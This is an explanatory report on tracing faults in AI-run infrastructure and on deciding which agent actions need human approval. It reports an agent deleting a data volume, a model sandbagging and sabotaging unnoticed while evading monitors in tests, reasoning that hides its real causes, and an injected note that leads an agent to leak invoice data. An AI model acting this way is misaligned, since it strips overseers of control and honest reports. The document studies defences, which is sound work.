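The controller's commands still contain evidence of the fault, and a computer can read them even if nobody is watching. A fault detector like the one Esna Ashari and Feron built runs a mathematical model of the healthy system alongside the real one and feeds it the same commands. In the town, the model would calculate that 4.5 units of extra effort should raise the pressure 4.5 units above normal. The real pressure is 0.5 units below normal, so the gap is 5 units, the full size of the leak.

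Esna Ashari and Feron tested three such detectors on a small laboratory helicopter while its automatic controller was running. They pushed the helicopter sideways, put a small weight on one of its propellers, and put a heavy weight on its main arm. All three detectors caught all three faults. One method, which used a separate detector for each fault, could also tell the faults apart.

This is strong evidence that feedback need not hide a fault from someone who records the controller's effort and has a good model. But the researchers chose the faults in advance, the faults were abrupt, and the manufacturer supplied the model. They acknowledge that nobody can repeat such a test for every possible condition and fault. A slow leak is harder to detect in a town where water use changes with the weather. If demand varies by 3 units from one evening to the next and the model does not predict it,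 a leak of 2 units looks like normal variation.

The model can also detect a fault and misidentify it. If the pumps are at half strength and there is no leak, the same calculation still gives a gap of 5, and a crew that trusted it would look for a leak that doesn't exist. Watching the controller's effort can reveal a fault well before the alarm at 2 would sound, but diagnosing it still requires a model of each possible fault or a test. It also requires people who still know how the pumps behave without the controller.

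## Why the cause of a fault is hard to find in a system run by AI

Suppose the operators know that something is wrong and have a list of every change since the system last worked. One of those changes is probably the cause, and engineers have a fast way to find it.

### Search by halves

If engineers have a list of 1,000 changes in the order they happened, they can restore the system to its state after change 500 and test it. If it fails, the harmful change is among the first 500, and if it works, the harmful change came later. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Programmers call this bisection. Andreas Zeller described a more general version in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (1999). His program took a few hours to find the one harmful change among 178,000 changed lines of GDB, a tool for examining faulty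 software.

Sometimes two changes cause harm only in combination. Suppose change 200 closes a valve, change 700 slows a pump, and the pressure fails only when both are in place. The system works until change 700 and fails from then on, so the crew's ten tests identify only the pump change. The crew speeds the pump up again and the pressure returns, but the valve stays closed and could cause another failure in combination with a later change.

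There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 changes, but the crew can find the right one in about 20 tests. They can go back to the last good state, apply change 700 on its own, and then search the other changes by adding them in halves, which takes about ten more tests. A total of 20 is close to the best possible, because no method can reliably pick one pair out of 499,500 with fewer than 19 yes-or-no answers.

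The second search requires putting the system into states it was never in, such as one with the slowed pump but without most of the changes before it. This is often possible in software, but usually not in a water network or a power grid. A crew that can't do it has to judge pairs of changes from the logs. At a minute per pair, checking them all would take 347 days without a break.

Bisection also needs a test that reliably fails on a bad state. If a bad state fails in only one run out of five, a single clean run is weak evidence that the state is good. The engineers would need 21 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of passing a bad state below 1%, or up to 210 runs over the ten steps.

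Masking can lead the search to the wrong change. If change 300 cracks a pipe and the controller compensates for the leak until change 800, every state in between looks healthy. Bisection would identify change 800 as the cause, though it may be a harmless adjustment that used up the last of the pumps' spare capacity.

The biggest obstacle is usually restoring an earlier state of the system. Bisection could search the invented town's 108 rounds of settings in seven tests. But if the crew wants to test the system as it was at three in the morning, they can restore only the settings. The water that was in the tank then has moved on, people are now awake and using more, and the crack may have grown. Each test would also take hours, because the water has to reach the far taps before anyone can measure the chlorine there. A simulator could run all seven tests in minutes, but if it models the pipes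 without the crack, every test would show a healthy system.

When operators can't rerun the system, they have to reason from what they know about how its parts affect one another. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* treats this as a search through a graph of causes and stresses how much the search depends on causal knowledge. If 1,000 parts form a chain, with each affecting the next, checking the middle one rules out half of them. If all 1,000 feed directly into the part that failed, each check rules out only one, and the search can take 999 checks. Like bisection, this method assumes a single cause.

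### What an opaque controller adds

A controller that changes settings every five minutes makes 1,000 rounds of changes in about three and a half days. The number of rounds makes a fault only slightly harder to trace, since doubling it adds just one test to a bisection, which halves the remaining candidates with each test. A bigger problem is that an opaque controller removes the shortcuts people use to avoid searching.

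Engineers usually know roughly why a colleague changed something, or they can ask. A crew investigating low chlorine can therefore skip changes made to fix a billing report and start with those meant to alter the flow. It can also check whether a reason still applies. If a valve remains closed for repairs that ended on Tuesday, the crew has probably found the cause. Without the reasons, the crew has to treat all 1,000 changes as equally suspect.

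The decision may also have depended on information that no longer exists. An agent with lasting memory acts partly on its own old notes, and *Always-On Agents* warns that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher when the agent searches its memory. Condensing notes can also delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. For example, an agent might record in February that a valve must stay closed until a repair is finished, shorten the note in May to "keep the valve closed", and close the valve again in June. An investigator would then find the instruction in the agent's notes but not the reason for it.

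Public documents about AI agents describe monitoring records more often than independent checks on the agents' work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 such documents, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of the documents, and independent checks in only 4. Shi and DiFranzo add that a log can list every tool an agent used but omit the version of the policy that allowed their use, and that the system that acted may also write the explanation of its action. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

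The controller can also change between the fault and the investigation. Many companies rent their models, and the supplier may alter a model or its harness, the software around it. After Anthropic published a post-mortem in April 2026 about a drop in quality, the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026) pointed out that a supplier's changes to the harness or the standing instructions can affect customers as much as a new model can. It advised customers to put their own prompt changes behind a switch so that they can turn them off separately. If the supplier's update caused the fault, it won't be on the operators' list of changes. Testing the last good state again would reveal this, because that state would now fail too, but operators who assume it still works would bisect 1,000 changes that didn't cause the fault.

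### How far to trust a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text were accurate and complete, it would supply much of the missing record. It is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave after the deletion, because the model writes it before acting.

A model's written reasoning can leave out the factor that determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, an operator would have read a plausible argument that omitted the real cause of the answer. These models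 are old by now, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. It may have to write out more of its reasoning when making a long plan for a water network.

The problem persists in newer models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The trade news site Forkast reported scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra on the measure of control over written reasoning.

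OpenAI added that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. It found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could be due to weaker monitoring, if the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning.

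OpenAI's tests measured whether a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour, but a crew investigating an honest mistake needs to know which facts the controller used. A model that isn't misbehaving may still explain its decisions well. But a model that does more of its work without writing it down leaves less evidence for either purpose, and AI developers may be moving toward such models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers of a neural network repeatedly before producing text. Several safety experts told the magazine that this didn't necessarily make Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the design further until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way of watching AI agents, according to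 Gizmodo.

Operators can test the reason an AI gives for an action. Suppose the stated reason for closing the valve was that a tank was more than half full. An engineer can feed the town's controller the same readings, but with the tank nearly empty. If the controller still closes the valve, the reason was wrong or incomplete. The test requires the same model and the same surrounding information, and the engineer has to repeat it if the model's answers vary.

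### Operators who no longer practise

Finding a fault takes someone who can think of the right test and understand its result. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why such people become scarce. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, including taking over when something goes wrong. That is the hardest part of the job, but operators no longer get practice for it, because the machine does the routine work that used to teach them how the plant behaves. After years of only watching screens, even an experienced operator may have lost the skill to take over.

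Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do so faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on simulators, but noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

Measurements of loss of skill in people who work with modern AI are recent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland. The clinics had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths in the bowel on the doctor's screen, and the doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those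 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period and 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may find less. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the tool arrived. That suggests the workload or the mix of patients had some effect. The doctors may still have lost skill, but data from three months in four clinics can't show how large any loss was or whether it lasted.

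A randomised experiment on programmers has a firmer design, but it measured learning rather than the loss of existing skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior developers to write code with a Python library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill needed to diagnose faults. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better in the quiz than people who had it write the code. The experiment was small. It found that people learned less, which is the problem a town would have if it hired its next crew after the controller arrived.

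People may not notice such effects in themselves. In a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR has since concluded that newer tools probably speed developers up, so the trial is better evidence that developers misjudge how AI affects their speed than that AI slows them down.

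Palcuie, who responds to outages of Anthropic's models, raised a similar worry in his 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* He asked what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback that works. He expects junior engineers to miss the easy incidents that would have prepared them for one the model can't solve. He presented this as an open question, without measurements.

### Diagnosis by AI

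Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI could not make up for operators' lack of diagnostic skill. In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 68 gigabytes of measurements and logs from 335 failures in three business software systems and asked for the cause of each failure. The best model, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of them, even with an agent built for the task.

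Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, found that today's models do far better on similar problems. They asked each AI system to name the faulty component in 90 failures from eight public collections, where a random guess would typically be right about 3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's general-purpose Codex harness, ranked a correct component first in 86.7% of cases. The earlier test was different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the progress is clearly large.

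In one case, requests to an online shop's inventory service were being refused. Inventory reported no errors because it had stopped receiving work, while the cart service that relied on it reported many. Statistical methods that look for rising numbers ranked inventory's falling request count second to last among 373 measurements. An older specialised agent, which followed a fixed procedure that never opened the logs, wrongly identified cart as the cause. Agents that could choose their own queries found the refused connections in cart's log and traced them to inventory. Across three mid-priced models, agents that could choose their own queries were right in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for the specialised agents.

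Bi and colleagues needed cases with a definite answer, so they excluded failures with several faults, failures that left no evidence in the records, and failures in systems that were already unhealthy. Of the 542 cases they screened, 194 did not qualify. These criteria would tend to exclude failures caused by interacting changes or masked faults. The study's figures are therefore good evidence about single faults that are plain in the records, but weak evidence about the faults that people find hardest to diagnose.

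Scores are lower on a test where a fault can have several causes. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 tasks, and a model gets nothing for a task if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, it loses marks for each wrong one it adds, so naming the only real cause and one false one earns half. The best score at its launch in May 2026 was 47%, and Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* later listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%. Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Models that investigated too much tended to report symptoms as causes.

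An AI may also name the right cause without enough evidence to confirm it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) recorded which evidence a model would need to confirm each diagnosis. On its two test systems, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of that evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases. A benchmark can mark such an answer correct because it has an answer key. Operators have no key during an outage, and if they see only a confidently stated cause, they can't tell a supported diagnosis from a lucky guess.

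Palcuie's experience fits both the good and the bad results. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude about a burst of server errors. Within minutes, it found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images, and that they belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same few days. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug.

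But Palcuie also described a fault that Claude kept misdiagnosing. Anthropic's servers store partial results so that they don't have to process a long conversation again for every new word. When that store breaks, the servers must redo the work, so a graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude concluded that customers were sending more requests and that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie had to correct it six or seven times. He could add this case to Claude's instructions, but he expected it to confuse correlation with cause in other cases, and he warned that a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation. This is one engineer's account, but as an Anthropic employee he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness.

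### A diagnosing model with the controller's blind spots

When the same model runs a system and diagnoses its faults, the faults left to diagnose may mostly be ones it doesn't understand. Suppose the model would recognise 87 out of 100 possible mistakes. While running the system, it might avoid 80 of those 87 because it can see what is wrong with them, but none of the other 13. Twenty mistakes would then happen, and the model could diagnose only 7 of them, or 35%. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the evidence a failure produces, which the model didn't have when it acted and which could make diagnosis easier. But it shows why a high benchmark score could overstate how well a model diagnoses its own errors.

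Switching to a stronger model might not be enough. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports a study that ran OpenRCA with five models and sorted their failures into twelve types. The most common types persisted in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't remove them. However, Bi and colleagues found that stronger models were usually more accurate and much more consistent, so some of these weaknesses shrink.

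In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that as fewer humans understand important domains, AI systems will do most of the work of catching and correcting bad behaviour by other AI systems. He doesn't consider this bad in itself, and his optimistic futures include it too. But people would have to trust the whole group of systems at once.

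Operators can check an AI's diagnosis even if they couldn't find the cause themselves. If the AI picks the right change out of 1,000, they can confirm it in one test by undoing that change and seeing whether the fault disappears. A binary search could take ten tests. Palcuie's team checks diagnoses this way when a rollback is easy. If the change can't be undone, or a wrong guess would make matters worse, operators have to judge the AI's reasoning, which requires knowing the system about as well as the people the AI replaced.

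## Deciding which changes an AI may make without approval

Because some changes can't be undone, operators can decide in advance which changes an AI may make alone and which need a person's approval. Economists explained in the 1970s why permanent changes deserve extra caution, and their argument also shows when being able to undo a change has very little value.

### The value of keeping options open

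A decision-maker who waits before making a permanent change can still make it later, and may learn something useful in the meantime that would come too late if they had gone ahead. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open option value. Anyone who compares only the average results of acting and not acting leaves it out, and will make permanent changes too often. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, published this argument in 1974.

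Suppose an AI proposes a change to the invented town's pumping schedule that gains 10 with probability 0.95 and permanently loses 100 with probability 0.05. Making the change now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so a controller that chooses by the average alone would make it.

The crew could instead wait and run a test, which lowers the payoff by 2. Suppose the test never rejects a good change and catches a bad one with probability q, and the crew cancels any change the test rejects. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 5(1 − q) − 2 = 2.5 + 5q, which exceeds the 4.5 from making the change without a test only if q is above 0.4.

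Now suppose the crew can reverse a bad change for 5 if they notice it in time, which happens with probability q. Acting now is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × [5q + 100(1 − q)] = 4.5 + 4.75q.

| Chance of catching a bad change (q) | Act now, no way back | Wait for the test | Act now, reverse if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.25 |

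In the first row, being able to reverse the change adds nothing, because nobody would know to do it. When the crew can both detect a problem and reverse the change, acting now beats waiting in every row, because the test costs 2 every time and a reversal costs 5 only occasionally. That is a good reason to let an AI act alone on changes that its operators would notice and could undo. A controller that masks faults lowers q, so a change that looks safe to delegate might not be.

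### Side-effect penalties for learning agents

Before companies gave language-model agents access to live systems, researchers tried to build caution into the objective of agents trained with reinforcement learning, which teaches an agent to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent loses no reward by breaking a vase on the way, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for side effects.

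Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the current state of the world, s, with a baseline state, b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. With N possible states, the penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

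The penalty d is the average loss of access to other states, and easier access to one state does not offset a loss of access to another. The agent maximises its reward minus β × d, and the designers choose β according to how much they care about side effects. If reachability is either 0 or 1, and the agent could reach all ten states from the baseline but only seven after its action, d is 0.3.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used goals instead of states in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well it could do at goal i if it took action a in state s and then tried its best at that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

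penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The researchers divide this sum by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) and multiply it by a weight, λ. Suppose closing a valve cuts the agent's attainable score on one goal from 8 to 5 and raises it on another from 6 to 7. Before weighting, the penalty is (3 + 1)/(8 + 6), or about 0.29. This version penalizes gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring more power than its task needs.

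Both groups tested their penalties in small grid puzzles. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good. Agents with a suitable penalty took a longer route that left the box movable. Turner and colleagues' agents behaved cautiously even when their auxiliary goals were randomly generated.

Krakovna and colleagues found problems with two baselines. When they compared the world with its starting state, the agent stopped a person from eating sushi off a conveyor belt, because eating it would be irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems in the puzzles. This baseline suits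 a running controller less well, because doing nothing can be dangerous. If the town's controller stopped dosing chlorine, people could fall ill.

Later work used harder settings. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that using a single random auxiliary goal prevented many side effects in SafeLife, a larger simulated world, with little loss of performance. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for staying able to do possible future tasks. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to guess which of two events came first. If the network can always tell, the change is probably irreversible, as when a vase breaks. According to Waghmare and Sufi, a 2026 system called POLAR searches for actions that could undo a proposed action and rejects the proposal if those actions look inadequate.

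All these methods depend on the information the agent has about its world. The town's controller had no information about the cracked main, so it would have rated closing the valve as fully reversible. A person who knows what a tool does can write that down in advance.

### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes sorts each call an agent makes to a tool into one of five classes, according to what someone could restore afterwards. The examples below are the draft labels from their registry, which covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

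| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Reading a database |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Saving a new version of code |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
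| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act alone | Overwriting rows in a database |

A change qualifies as R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R3 automatically includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical equipment. If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the worst one, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes don't measure severity, so an R2 action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

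PocketOS's deleted volume could count as R3 or R4, depending on whether the person labelling it knew that Railway could restore it. Either way, the policy would have stopped the agent and brought in a person, provided the request passed through the software that enforces the policy.

The registry labels 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. These labels are drafts, and the evidence for them is thin. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some of the differences were over who could carry out a recovery or whether an outsider might have seen the change. Tools can also carry hints about whether they are read-only or destructive, and these hints led to a different class from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools where the two could be compared.

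Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approvals the system would require by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of these, the agent read material containing planted malicious instructions, and the other 1,209 were ordinary. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a specific action. They added a session guard. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any tool that can send data out as R4 unless operators have approved the destination.

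| Rule | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes added nine approval requests, although the researchers had hoped they would reduce the number. They also caught 11 more attacks, but only because the system treated web visits as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, it caught 18 attacks, the same as the baseline. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interrupting anyone. Letting agents add to private files after saving a copy removed just one request from the ordinary runs.

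The recovery tests show why a label for how reversible an action is should state the conditions under which it applies. When an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four tests. A merge program removed only the agent's edit, but a person had to decide what to keep if both edits touched the same line. In Git, a program that stores versions of code, the documented way to undo a saved version lost the record of an unfinished merge, although the action is labeled R1 in the registry. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

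Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their system reduces harm in practice. They studied recorded runs from one model and did not see how an agent or a user would respond to a request for approval. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules.

The policy also works badly for some controllers. Adjusting a valve or a pump changes physical equipment, so it belongs in R3 and needs approval every time. The town's controller acts every five minutes, so it would need 288 approvals a day. A crew could more sensibly approve a range of settings once, such as how slow the eastern pumps may run, and require a request only outside that range.

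### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A rule that applies to each change separately can allow a series of changes that together cause irreversible damage. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup, which seems safe because the live database is intact, and an hour later rewrites the live database, which seems safe on the assumption that a backup still exists. Either step alone would be recoverable, but together they destroy both copies. Limits on the size of each change have the same weakness. If a controller may slow a pump by at most 5% of its current speed at a time, ten changes in 50 minutes can bring it down to about 60% of its original speed.

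Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing permission systems miss such sequences because they decide each request independently. He proposes rules that, like the session guard, depend on what the agent has already done. An equivalent rule for pumps would cap the total change in a day, and one for backups would check that a backup still exists at the moment of rewriting.

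People who approve actions one at a time can miss the same violations as software that checks them one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

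The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
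| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed reviewers, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it was uncertain, because the statistical interval for the difference between the last two screens included zero. With each of these two screens, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a link across several steps.

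Approval is a kind of test, so these figures can be used in the earlier example. Suppose each review reduces the payoff by 2 and a wrongly refused change gains nothing. With the short description, approval is worth 9.5 × 0.917 − 5 × 0.55 − 2, or about 4.0, which is less than the 4.5 from letting the AI act alone. With the full log it is worth about 4.7, and with the consequence screen about 4.9. The differences are small and the payoffs are invented, but the example shows that a poor approval screen can be worse than none. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and reviewers who see one unsafe request in twenty may well be less alert.

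A program that tracked where each file's contents came from did better than the reviewers. Hossain and colleagues report that it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers who receive many approval requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second system's reviewer is likely to approve a harmful action without noticing, even though that system looks stricter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

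*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

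Letting people set rules in advance gave less protection than the alternatives in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had them supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided on every action themselves, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rule-writers saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided on every action, and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer.

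Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133 at the time. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this experiment, but that doesn't refute the case against five hundred requests a day, because even 18 requests is a light load. Yan also compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference.

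The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. They may be watching the work instead of checking each step. That is reasonable for work they can undo, but interrupting an agent after a permanent deletion won't restore the data.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to focus a reviewer's attention where it matters, with actions classified by how reversible and how damaging they are. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. Yan's results suggest that much of the protection comes from the forbidden list, because a permanent ban doesn't depend on anyone paying attention later. But an agent may try another route after a refusal, so the block has to cover the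 outcome as well as the particular command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user could recover from an action.

### Official guidance and law

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Designers or operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, including system resets, deletion of critical records and sending data out of the network. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them, which also preserves evidence for later diagnosis. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and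 a person approve high-stakes ones. But agents built on the same model may share its blind spots, so their agreement could be weak evidence that an action is safe.

Separate guidance covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI does change the control logic, the guidance recommends using safety thresholds or independent sensors to trigger human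 intervention.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no standing connection back to the plant. In such a design, the town's neural network could recommend a chlorine dose but not set it. CISA and its partners say the guidance is voluntary, and the May 2026 document is also advice, so a town could lawfully ignore both unless another rule applied.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require a person to approve each change. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their decisions and stop them in a safe state. The design must also help those people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign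 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 has a two-person rule only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must generally confirm a result before anyone acts on it. The town's controller might count as high-risk because its chlorine dosing protects residents' health, but the definition of a safety component is open to interpretation.

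These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Even a company that follows all of this may be unable to show outsiders that it does. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 6 clearly showed the point at which a person or a policy could stop an agent, and only 2 clearly showed a means of recovery. They argue that approval should come before changes that are hard to reverse, because consent recorded after a payment has gone out comes too late.

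## Detecting a harmful change before the damage is permanent

An approval rule can only stop changes that somebody recognises as dangerous beforehand. The crew in the invented town might well have approved the valve change because it looked sensible. After a change like that, avoiding permanent damage depends on how quickly the operators notice the problem.

### The race against the recovery window

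Operators can still repair a harmful change if

time to detect + time to decide + time to restore < recovery window.

In the town, the valve closed at one in the morning. Suppose people started drinking the water at six, which left a window of five hours, and the crew needed an hour to agree on a response and two hours to flush the eastern tank. The crew had to detect the problem by three in the morning. It noticed at ten, so a faster decision or repair would still have come after people started drinking the water.

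Operators can also allow more time to catch a harmful change before the damage is permanent. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, for example, and a town could hold water in a tank until someone has tested it.

Some of the delay in detecting a failure comes from how monitoring works. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) examines computer networks that keep sending traffic over a link after it has failed. If silence is the only sign of failure, and the monitoring program waits 30 seconds before treating silence as a failure, detection takes at least 30 seconds. Borrill reports delays ranging from microseconds inside a single computer to hours in internet routing. He is arguing for his own network design, but the minimum delay follows almost by definition from the waiting period.

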